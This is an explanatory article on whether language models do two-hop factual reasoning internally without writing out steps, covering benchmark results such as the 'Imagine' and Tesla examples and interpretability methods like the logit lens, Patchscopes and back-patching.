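The overall figures reflect the dataset's mix of questions more than the models' ability. Summed across categories, 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. As Yang and colleagues point out, the same models would have looked much stronger on a dataset made mostly of country questions. The impressive results for countries also come from a small set of questions, most of them about national anthems.

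Nobody has established why countries are so much easier. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often presents facts about countries together, which would give models practice at linking them. They stress that this is untested.

The models had the knowledge they needed. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its composability rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" didn't help, and its composability was 6.1%. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family, but size helped much more when the models could write out their reasoning.

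Yang and colleagues also built a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but no filters against shortcuts. On average, models scored about three times higher on it. Scores on other datasets without such filters may also be inflated by shortcuts.

The cleanest evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a much weaker model. Its developers released its training sequences in order, along with snapshots of the model during training, so Yang and colleagues could check that no sequence contained both the head and the answer. For 110 questions, the model knew both single facts at some point and didn't appear to be guessing. It answered 13 of these combined questions correctly at some point, 12 of them only after learning both facts. Thirteen cases is not many, but they are hard to explain as memorised links.

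### Better results from newer models

Greenblatt's test, published in January 2026, also uses facts that models already know. One of his examples, which asks for the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, shows how a question can limit shortcuts. Tesla and the answer, radon, are unlikely to appear together in text, so a model has probably not memorised a link between them. A random guess among the 118 elements would be right less than 1% of the time. Even a model that guessed an age between 60 and 89 would be right only one time in 30.

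The bridge in that question is a number, like the years that the best models of 2024 failed on. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless got nearly half of Greenblatt's two-hop questions right without filler tokens, and more with them. Filler tokens helped even more on three-hop questions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that they raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these from 18% to 34% in Greenblatt's tests. Greenblatt found that repeating the question several times helped about as much.

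Filler adds positions but no layers, so it gives the model extra room to work in rather than a longer sequence of steps.

Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks asks for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state such as Haryana. Adding dots after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. (Last letters are easier to guess than names, so these scores aren't comparable with Greenblatt's.)

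Several details fit the explanation about room to work:

- On a related task that adds a number to a recalled fact, dots, counting and the alphabet all helped DeepSeek about equally. Scrambled sequences helped less.
- Filler before the question didn't help at all, presumably because the model hasn't read the question yet.
- More filler helped up to a point, after which accuracy levelled off and then fell.

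The effect isn't universal. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, improved only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and didn't improve on addition. The effect also seems fairly recent. Brauer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots in the commercial models of the time and saw no benefit.

Later in 2026, Subramani published on LessWrong a small comparison of two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 24 prompts, each run at least 20 times on each model, and the models were told to give the final answer as their first token. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

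In one group of prompts, Subramani kept the ending the same and made the starting point more and more indirect. The model had to identify a city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element whose atomic number equals that count.

| How the prompt identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
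| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube given as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls with each added hop, roughly as expected if it can fail at each one. Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers to whole questions, because Subramani made up many of the questions and left the answers out of the LessWrong post so that future models wouldn't train on them.

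Guessing is a bigger concern. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that picked one of those seven elements at random would be right about 14% of the time. Sol's 30% on the easiest version may therefore not mean much. Astra's 100% is clearly meaningful, but running one question 20 times only measures how reliably the model answers that question. It doesn't show how many other questions the model could answer.

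In Subramani's rough summary, Astra can handle four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, while Sol can handle two or three. Both models scored zero on a prompt that asked them to decode a cipher from an example.

A broader test in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also showed much higher performance on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including n-hop look-up. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, whereas GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four.

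One possible reason for the jump is that Astra may be a looped transformer, which passes the hidden state through the same layers more than once. Subramani thinks this could give the model several chances to use the early layers where it retrieves facts, which would suit multi-hop questions well. But Raschka still describes the claims about Astra's architecture as rumours, and according to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model.

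Subramani is fairly confident that Astra answered without reasoning in text, because OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every run, none of the outputs contained reasoning, and the model got some of the hardest questions wrong. Outsiders can't check the reported token counts.

### What the answers leave open

If a model passes a well-controlled test, it probably used every part of the question, which means it combined facts it had learned separately. But passing doesn't show that the model represented the bridge entity along the way.

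Khandelwal and Pavlick tried to read the bridge from Llama 3 3B's hidden states on two-hop questions it had answered correctly. The English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word when the task was to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, but they found no sign of the director when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, the strength of the bridge signal was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22).

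Their questions weren't filtered for shortcuts, so the model may have memorised some of the links between films and years. It may also have represented the director in a form their method couldn't detect. Accuracy scores don't show which of these happened.

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. A model that fails the combined question may not have found the bridge, may have found it but been unable to use it, or may have failed only because of the wording. Answers like "Denmark" help narrow down the cause, but most mistakes are less informative.

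Results about what models can't do also go out of date quickly. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) claimed in its subtitle that models trained on two linked facts fail to learn the connection between them. It based this claim on invented facts, which raise separate problems. The revised version, more cautiously titled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, says that models frequently fail when they have to answer immediately.

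Yang and colleagues' figure of about 6% for year questions was a fair description of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. The gap between that figure and Gemini 3 Pro's 60% isn't a fair measure of progress, because the questions were different and Gemini had filler tokens. Greenblatt's comparison is fairer because it used the same questions throughout, and Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-4 even without filler tokens. Any claim that language models can barely do two-hop reasoning without writing out the intermediate step therefore needs to specify the model and the date.

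## The first hop: finding the bridge entity in hidden states

If a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through the bridge entity, John Lennon, it must represent him somewhere in the forward pass. Researchers look for this representation by converting hidden states into words. Earlier work on how models recall single facts gives them a good idea of where to look.

### How a model recalls one fact

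Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They call Beats Music the subject and Apple the attribute. For each of two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. Their account has three steps:

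1. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token, "Music". The state comes to encode many facts about the company, whether or not the prompt asks for them.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last token reads from "Music" and extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

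The measure of enrichment in the first step is the share of each hidden state's 50 highest-scoring words that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention output in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

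They then stopped the last token from attending to the subject. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

The extraction step fits most but not all prompts. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer made the final answer its top-scoring word for 68% of prompts, while the MLPs did this for 31%. The answer typically ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state at that point, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

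*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several kinds of attention head contribute to the selection. On prompts of the form "[athlete] plays the sport of", some heads read mainly from the athlete's name and extract facts about that person, including irrelevant ones. Others read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers without singling out the right one. Mixed heads do both. The model adds up their contributions, much as in Nanda's Michael Jordan example, where several influences all promote "basketball".

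### When the subject is a description

In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the prompt contains the subject's name, so the early layers can enrich it directly. The two-hop version replaces the name with a description ending in "Imagine". That last token is the natural place to represent Lennon, because no earlier position has all the information needed to identify him. There the model has to combine a subject and a relation, as it normally would at the end of a one-fact prompt, even though the next word is "is" and not "John".

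Enrichment makes the first hop harder to study. If the early layers add many facts about the song to the hidden state at "Imagine", Lennon could show up there even when the prompt asks what year the song came out. The associations can also be loose. In Geva and colleagues' examples, GPT-2's hidden state for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, yielded "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So a researcher who finds "Lennon" at "Imagine" still has to check whether the words "the performer of" helped produce it.

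### The logit lens

The simplest way to read a hidden state is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one:

p = softmax(W_U h)

Here h is the hidden state at some layer and token, W_U is the model's output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Researchers often apply the model's final normalisation step to h first. If "Lennon" gets a high probability at "Imagine", the hidden state there probably encodes Lennon.

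The logit lens needs no training, but it often misses information. It applies the model's output matrix, which suits the last layer, to earlier layers that may encode the same information in another form. It also scores single tokens, so a researcher looking for John Lennon may have to look for just "John". The Jacobian lens, a newer readout, ranks words by how strongly a hidden state inclines the model to say them, either immediately or later.

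*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, published in February 2024, built its main measure on the logit lens. Yang and her co-authors defined an internal entity recall score:

recall score = log p(first token of the bridge entity's name)

Yang et al. (2024) measured how strongly a model's hidden states recalled the bridge entity at the last token of its description, such as "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their dataset, TwoHopFact, pairs each two-hop prompt, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They included prompts the model got wrong to detect a two-hop pathway even when something else determined the answer.

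The test of the first hop compares the score for Stevie Wonder after the original description, "the singer of 'Superstition'", with the score after a changed one. The change replaces either the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, giving phrases like "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model ignored the description, the original would score higher about half the time.

For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt (p₂) and the one-hop prompt (p₁):

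consistency = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

The consistency score uses cross-entropy to compare the two sets of predictions, and a higher score means they are more alike. The researchers calculated which small change to the hidden state would raise the recall score fastest, then whether that change would raise or lower consistency. If the model uses its representation of Stevie Wonder to find his mother, strengthening that representation should bring the two sets of predictions closer together.

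The table shows the share of prompts that passed each test, at whichever layer gave the best result. Chance is 50%.

| Test | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hop, changing the song or other head entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models showed stronger evidence of the first hop but not of the second. In the smallest model, at most 46% of prompts passed the tests for both hops, compared with 25% expected by chance.

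The high baseline makes these percentages look stronger than they are. If prompts without any real effect split evenly, a 78% pass rate means a real effect in about 56% of prompts. The 71% for the smallest model comes from the last of its 32 layers. Nothing the model computes there at "Superstition" can reach the end of the prompt, so the second hop couldn't have used it. The 63% for changing the relation is more relevant because it comes from a middle layer.

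The averages also combine very different results from different types of question. When the prompt asked who founded a person's undergraduate university, the second-hop test passed more than 80% of the time at every model size. Other types showed almost no sign of two-hop reasoning.

The second-hop results may be weak partly because the test only measures the effect of making the hidden state more like the word "Stevie", and the later layers may rely on some other part of the representation. Yang and her co-authors say their results could be a lower bound for this sort of reason.

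They suggested that the flat second-hop results might explain why the compositionality gap hadn't shrunk with model size. That explanation was reasonable for models of the time, but it was based on three sizes of one 2023 model family. Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that the gap did shrink with size in Llama 3, and newer models are much better at two-hop questions.

### Patchscopes

Patchscopes use the model itself to put a hidden state into words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, present the method as a general framework that includes the logit lens as a special case. To look for Lennon, a researcher would:

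1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state at "Imagine" from one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that gives a few names with short descriptions, such as Syria and Samsung, and ends with a placeholder, "x".
3. Run the model on the second prompt up to some layer, and replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish the forward pass and continue writing.

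If the model then describes John Lennon, the researcher concludes that the saved state encoded him. The second prompt doesn't mention "Imagine", so any information the model has about the original question must come from the saved state.

The descriptions can show how a representation develops. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open model. Given a state from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself. The logit lens usually shows no clear pattern in layers this early.

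Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes on six open models, after removing questions that a model could answer without the head entity or without the first relation. They found the bridge at the last token of the head entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. Among correct answers alone, the range was 46% to 75%. In the remaining cases, Patchscopes may have missed the bridge, or the model may have answered without it.

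They also found that the representation seems to change form between layers. States from early layers often led the model to name the bridge when it had more layers to run, even though the bridge wasn't among the logit lens's top words. States from later layers led the model to name it almost only when inserted after the final layer, which is roughly the same as using the logit lens. The model may therefore first represent the bridge in a form suited to further processing and later in a form closer to an output word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw a similar pattern when extracting facts about named entities, and they attribute it to later layers preparing for the next token.

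Errors with Patchscopes typically arise because the layers after the patch can add information of their own. In one test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the hidden state for a company's name into a prompt asking for the CEO. The model named the right person 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a linear probe. The patched state may have contained the CEO's name, or it may have identified only the company, with the later layers supplying the name.

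### Trained self-interpretation adapters

Inserting a hidden state into a new prompt can also produce fluent nonsense. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give the example of a feature that is active on code for handling events such as mouse clicks. The model described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth when they inserted it at one strength, and as a formal meeting when they inserted it at another.

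They trained a small adapter to make the descriptions more reliable. It adjusts the vector before the model reads it:

f(h) = αh + b

The number α changes the vector's length, and the vector b shifts it by the same amount every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,097 trainable numbers. Training doesn't change the language model. To build the adapter's training data, the researchers asked the model about nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, recorded a hidden state for each, and paired it with written descriptions of the topic. To read a new state, they apply the adapter and insert the result into a prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder.

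The bridge test used TwoHopFact prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", where the bridge is Plato and the answer is Athens. It used 500 questions, sampled from the 5,546 that Llama answered correctly without written reasoning and for which it could also name the bridge when asked directly.

The trained adapter found the bridge in 91.0% of the 500 prompts, compared with 56.4% without training. It did somewhat better than linear probes, which were trained, one per layer, to map hidden states to text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a piece of text). The adapter scored 73.0% and the probes 67.0% when each method used its best layer, and 91.0% and 85.6% across all layers and positions.

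A prompt counts as a success in the 91% figure if at least one description names the bridge, and the researchers generated about 6,400 descriptions per prompt (32 layers, 20 token positions and ten samples of each). Even if only one description in 10,000 named the bridge by chance, nearly half the prompts would count as successes, assuming the chance matches were independent. But chance probably doesn't explain most of the result. On prompts where both methods succeeded, 4.26% of the descriptions (about 270 per prompt) named the bridge with the trained adapter, compared with 0.38% (about 24) without training.

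The bridge usually became readable only once the model reached the identifying word, such as "Republic". The method without training detected it mostly at a single token, while the trained method detected it across more tokens and layers. However, Pepper and colleagues aligned the prompts by the first token where either method's detection rate passed 0.1%, so their combined chart would show a sudden start regardless of where in the sentence the bridge became readable.

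The adapter's training data affects its errors. Pepper and colleagues also trained an adapter on labelled features from sparse autoencoders, and it found the bridge in only 66.4% of prompts, often describing the current word instead of the larger idea. The Wikipedia adapter may have the opposite bias. Most of the benefit of training comes from the fixed vector b, which by itself makes the model produce generic descriptions like those in the training data. Because the Wikipedia adapter was trained to name well-known topics, it may be more likely to name Plato whatever the state contains.

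### When the reading tool does the reasoning

The adapter inserts its vector before the first layer, so the whole model runs on it. If the state at "Republic" encoded only the book and the fact that the prompt asks for its author, the model could work out "Plato" while producing the description. Pepper and colleagues had kept only questions where the model could make this inference. They also scored generously, counting any description that contains a name for the bridge as a success. "Plato's Republic" would count, even though it describes the book.

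*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether tools of this kind need the hidden states. The researchers gave the describing model the original text instead, and on some existing tests the hidden states seemed to add nothing to what the model could get from the text. The same objection applies to the Plato example, because a model that could read "the author of the novel The Republic" would name Plato without seeing any hidden state.

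The linear probes are some evidence against this explanation, since they don't run the language model after reading the state. But text embeddings tend to place related topics close together, so a probe that detected only The Republic might still produce an embedding close to Plato's.

The logit lens does too little computation to plausibly work out the bridge entity itself, so the TwoHopFact results are more convincing here, despite their modest size. At LLaMA-2 70B's best layer, the bridge entity scored higher with the original relation than with a replacement for 76% of prompts across all question types. In the "Superstition" example, the word "singer" may just raise the scores of singers in general. That can't explain the effect of changing the song, but an association between "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder could. Together, the two effects might produce his name without any more elaborate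 process. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that models recall ordinary facts by adding up influences in much this way, so it would still be reasonable to call that a first hop.

The same change of relation would be a useful test for adapters. If the model produced "Plato" just as often for "a critic of The Republic", the original result would be weak evidence about the first hop.

### Readable bridges the model may not use

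A model can also represent the bridge for reasons other than the second hop. To check the recall score, Yang and her co-authors ended the prompt with a comma after "the singer of 'Superstition'". Raising the score in the middle and later layers usually made the model more likely to write "Stevie" next. This supports the score as a measure of recall, but it also suggests that the model might represent Stevie Wonder because his name could plausibly come next.

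Ghandeharioun and colleagues have better evidence that later computation can use the bridge representation. They asked Vicuna 13B to name, for example, the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script, where the bridge is Microsoft. They copied the hidden state from the end of the company's description to the position just before the description began, where a company name would normally go. With this change, the model answered 23 of 46 questions correctly, up from 9.

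The sample is small, and the researchers counted a success if any combination of source and target layers worked. They also relied on knowing where the description started. The result shows that the model can retrieve a CEO from the rerouted state, but not that it uses the state this way in an ordinary run. The layers after the patch may also have done part of the first hop.

Biran and colleagues could read the bridge from the model's hidden states about as often when it answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly. For LLaMA 2 13B, the rates were 48% for wrong answers and 49% for correct ones. For LLaMA 3 8B, both were 46%. The wrong answers all came from questions where the model could recall both facts separately, so in many cases it knew a fact such as who Lennon's wife was, had Lennon's identity available at "Imagine", and still failed to name her. The researchers suggest that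 the model often identifies the bridge too late to use it.

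## The second hop: from bridge entity to answer, and why it can start too late

Sometimes a model knows who performed "Imagine" and who that performer's spouse is, but still fails to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Biran and colleagues suspect that in these cases the second hop starts too late. It takes place at a later token and in higher layers than the first hop, and by then the computation may have passed the layers that store the fact it needs.

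### From "Imagine" to "is"

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes at the tokens "Imagine" and "is" to find the first layer whose hidden state made the model name the bridge or the answer. They also used attention knockout, Geva and colleagues' method of blocking attention between tokens. If the model stops giving the right answer when "is" can't attend to "Imagine" in a window of seven layers, those layers probably carry important information from "Imagine" to "is".

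The table gives the average layer for each stage on prompts the models answered correctly.

| Model | Total layers | Bridge readable at end of first hop | Information moves to final token | Answer readable at final token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
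| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

On average, the stages come in the same order in all six models. But each average covers only the prompts where the method detected something, so the table doesn't show that every prompt follows this order.

It is less clear what moves to the final token. In three of the models, the bridge becomes readable there later, on average, than the answer does (layer 35.2 against 30.7 in LLaMA 3 70B). This counts against the simplest account, in which Lennon's identity arrives at "is" and the model then looks up his wife. Attention may sometimes pick up "Yoko Ono" directly from "Imagine". The hidden state there already includes the words "spouse of", and Geva and colleagues found that attention extracts answers to single-fact prompts in a similar way.

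The upper layers then turn the answer into a prediction. In the models Biran and colleagues studied, the MLPs do more of this than attention does, whereas Geva and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-2.

### The relation reaches the final token first

In Geva and colleagues' experiments, information about the relation reached the final token before information about the subject. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) measured this delay on single-fact prompts in four open models with 28 to 36 layers.

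To test the relation, Agarwal copied the final token's hidden state from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is". If the model then output "French", the copied state had determined which relation the model applied. To test the entity, Agarwal copied the state from "The capital of Japan is" into the prompt about France and checked whether the model output "Tokyo". The onset is the first layer where the copy works more than 40% of the time, provided it also does so at the next layer tested.

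The relation's onset came between layers 6 and 16, depending on the model, and the entity's came 10 to 16 layers later, between layers 18 and 32. The paper describes this gap in "tested layers", but it tested only every other layer, so the gap spans five to eight tested layers. With a 50% threshold, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, but the relation still comes first in every model.

The delay doesn't mean the model is slow to recognise the country. In early layers, copying the hidden state at the country's name changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while copying the final token's state almost never did.

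One weakness of the entity test is that it can't distinguish the arrival of the country from the arrival of the answer, because a late state from the Japan prompt may already contain "Tokyo". The relation test controls for this. When Agarwal copied the state from "The official language of Japan is" into the France prompt, the models output "French" about 80% of the time at the best layer and rarely output "Japanese".

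Agarwal leaves multi-hop questions to future work. If they follow the same pattern, the final token in the Lennon prompt encodes "spouse of" early, and the second hop can't start until information about Lennon is available.

### Why depth sets a deadline

Each layer has its own parameters and runs once per forward pass. If layer 12 stores a fact, the model can retrieve it there only if the hidden state entering that layer already contains the information needed to look it up.

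Suppose an invented 32-layer model stores the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono in layers 12 to 18 and nowhere else. Let b be the layer that identifies the bridge, m the layer whose attention carries it to the final token, and s the last layer that stores the second fact. The second hop can work only if:

b < m ≤ s

(The last sign allows for equality because, in this model, attention runs before the MLP within each layer.) Here s is 18, and three prompts show what can happen:

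- "The spouse of John Lennon is" contains the name, so the model has no first hop to do and can move his identity to the final token by layer 12.
- In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model identifies Lennon at layer 8 and moves this information at layer 11. Layers 12 to 18 then retrieve "Yoko Ono".
- With an obscure Lennon song, the model identifies him only at layer 17 and moves the information at layer 20. Twelve layers remain after that, but none of them stores the marriage.

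The model fails on the third prompt even though it has stored both facts. Adding more layers at the top wouldn't help unless training had put another copy of the second fact in them. The model can also fail by moving information too soon. If attention reads from the song title at layer 6, but information about Lennon only appears there at layer 8, the final token doesn't receive it.

LLaMA 3 8B fits this account well. When it answered wrongly, the bridge became readable at layer 11.9 on average, three layers later than when it answered correctly. In these wrong answers, information moved to the final token at layer 7.5, before the model had identified the bridge.

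The other models fit less well. The bridge appeared later for wrong answers in four of the six models, but in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier. The comparison of when information moved also used two different standards. For correct answers, a knockout counted only if it made the model answer wrongly, but for wrong answers, any change in the text counted. The looser standard could make the movement seem earlier for wrong answers.

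### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by giving the model a second chance at its early layers. Their method, back-patching, works like this:

1. Choose a two-hop prompt that the model gets wrong even though it knows both facts.
2. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at one token from a source layer. The token is either the last one of the first hop ("Imagine") or the last one of the prompt ("is").
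3. Run the same prompt again and insert the saved state at the same token, but at an earlier target layer.
4. Let the model finish the forward pass and generate an answer.
5. Try this with different pairs of layers, and count the prompt as repaired if any pair produces the right answer.

In the invented model, a researcher could save the state at "is" after layer 20, when it contains Lennon's identity, and insert it at layer 10. Layers 12 to 18 would then run with Lennon already identified and could retrieve his wife's name.

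Across the six models, back-patching at the end of the first hop repaired 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, and back-patching at the final token repaired 36% to 62%. The 66% comes from Pythia 6.9B, one of the weaker models, while LLaMA 3 8B reached 47% at best.

Biran and colleagues take this as strong support for their account, and patching worked at roughly the layers it predicts. At the final token of LLaMA 2 13B, patches from high layers into low ones worked best. Patches into the highest layers at the end of the first hop never worked, presumably because too few layers remained.

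Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw something similar when they moved the bridge's hidden state to an earlier position in the prompt. Inserting it at layers 6 to 16 worked best. They think later layers failed because the model had already processed the second relation and copied the result to the final token.

*Auto-Patching* (2025) kept the source and target five layers apart and got its best accuracy with source layers around 10 to 12. It attributes the drop in accuracy at later source layers to hidden states becoming too specialised for predicting the next token.

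### What baseline back-patching needs

A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers with the target below the source, and a prompt counts as repaired if a patch between any one pair succeeds. If a meaningless patch had a 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 496 independent attempts would repair about 63% of the prompts (1 − 0.998⁴⁹⁶). The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the attempts aren't independent. But some wrong answers are near misses, which almost any disturbance might tip towards the right answer.

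Biran and colleagues report no random baseline. The most useful one would be to take the hidden state from another prompt with the same relations but a different bridge and answer, then search the same pairs of layers. If a state about Bob Dylan repaired the Lennon prompt nearly as often as the prompt's own state did, the repairs would be weak evidence about timing. The pattern of successful layers helps only partly, because a patch near the top of the model has few layers left in which to change the output, whatever it contains.

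Researchers could also choose one pair of layers using half the prompts and test it on the other half. This would show whether back-patching works without searching for a pair that gives the right answer on each prompt, and how much a fixed patch damages answers that were already correct. Biran and colleagues report that 100% of the already correct answers survived, but this means only that each one survived under at least one pair.

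Even if back-patching corrected more answers than a baseline, there would be more than one possible explanation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes the sequential account and suggests that back-patching makes up for weak recall in the shallow layers by making them more likely to recall entities from later in the chain. In the Lennon example, the patch might just strengthen a weak signal for "Yoko Ono" that the early layers had already produced.

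### A similar failure with images

Models that take images as input can have the same problem. To say which country a pictured glacier is in, the model must identify the glacier and then recall a fact about it. Many of these models are text models with an image encoder attached. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Late to Recall* that some of them identify the pictured entity only after the early layers that would recall facts about it.

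They asked 14 models questions about pictures. For comparison, they gave the underlying text model, or the same model without the picture, the entity's name instead. They discarded any question where the model misidentified the picture. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures, though six of those dropped by five percentage points or less. The LLaVA models, which had relatively little image training, did much worse, with LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy falling from 44% to 28%.

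Linear probes suggested why some models lost more accuracy than others. In three LLaVA models, the probes identified the pictured object poorly from early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost little or no accuracy, the probes identified the object well from the early layers onward.

For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues then took 100 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and its text-only counterpart had answered correctly. They copied the text-only model's early MLP outputs for the entity's name into the LLaVA model. They compared this with back-patching and with random patching, which put the same outputs at a random position.

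| Method | Average share of wrong answers repaired |
| --- | --- |
| Text model's MLP outputs at a chosen position | 35% |
| The same outputs at a random position | 16% |
| Back-patching | 13% |

The 35% suggests that the image models were missing something the early layers normally provide. But Venhoff and colleagues chose the position by estimating where the patch would most favour the text model's answer, which was correct on all these questions. They did not choose positions this way for the random patches. A fairer control would use the same selection method but insert outputs for a different entity.

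Back-patching did slightly worse than random patching here. This doesn't refute Biran and colleagues' result, because the models were different and the random patches still contained information about the right entity. Venhoff and colleagues also used one fixed range of layers for each model, such as copying layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11, rather than searching for a pair of layers that worked on each question. Still, the low figure makes it seem more important to have a baseline for the original result.

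If late recognition is the problem, writing the entity's name first should help, because the early layers can then process it as text. Chain-of-thought prompting raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37% and Pixtral Large from 56% to 71%, almost level with its text-only counterpart. It didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, which often gave badly structured responses.

### When the bridge beats the answer

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) agree that some second hops start too late, but find that the late layers still contain part of the second fact. They studied prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge is Maria and the answer is Leopold.

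This word order is harder than the one in the Lennon prompt. "Mother" comes before "spouse", so the hidden state at "mother" can't include the second relation. It is identical to the hidden state at "mother" in "Mozart's mother is", which the model has to complete with "Maria".

Their account of single-fact recall in LLaMA 2 7B has four stages:

1. MLPs at the entity's name add information about Mozart.
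2. Attention at the same position extracts his attributes, including the names of both parents.
3. MLPs at the relation and the final token combine these attributes with "mother".
4. Attention and MLPs at those later positions select "Maria".

The first two stages rely on knowledge in roughly layers 7 to 20, and the last two on knowledge in layers 20 to 31. A second hop should go through the same stages for Maria. But in the failures, the model picked up information about her from the word "mother" only around layer 28. The remaining layers could still make "Leopold" more likely, but they made "Maria" even more likely.

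Among 568 prompts where all three entities were people, the correct answer ranked above two likely wrong ones 52.3% of the time. The bridge ranked first 42.4% of the time, and the head entity's own spouse (Constanze, for Mozart) 5.3%. This would explain why models asked for the capital of Hamlet's country often say "Denmark". The bridge is the obvious next word for part of the prompt, and the late layers have already prepared it as an output.

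Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, lets a low layer attend to hidden states from higher ones:

B = softmax(h_low W_Q (h_high W_K)ᵀ / √d) h_high W_V W_O

h_high comes from higher layers, which the model computed in an earlier run, whereas in ordinary attention h_low and h_high would come from the same layer. The W matrices are learned, and d is a scaling constant. The model adds B to the low layer's input and runs the forward pass again. Back attention is a trained form of back-patching that can also move information between tokens.

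Yu and colleagues added the new attention mechanism at layer 6 of four models and trained only its parameters. On Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8%, and the other three models gained about as much. For the Mozart prompt, the new attention at the final token focused on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as the theory predicts.

The comparison is with the original models, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. A test on arithmetic suggests the layer matters too. When Yu and colleagues trained back attention on sums of three numbers, accuracy peaked at 93.2% with back attention at layer 6 and fell steadily as they moved it higher. All these versions had the same training, but the higher ones had fewer layers left to use the information.

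### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs the same layers more than once. GPT-6 Astra is rumoured to use this design. If the invented 32-layer model ran its layers twice, it could identify Lennon late in the first pass and still retrieve his wife's name in layers 12 to 18 of the second.

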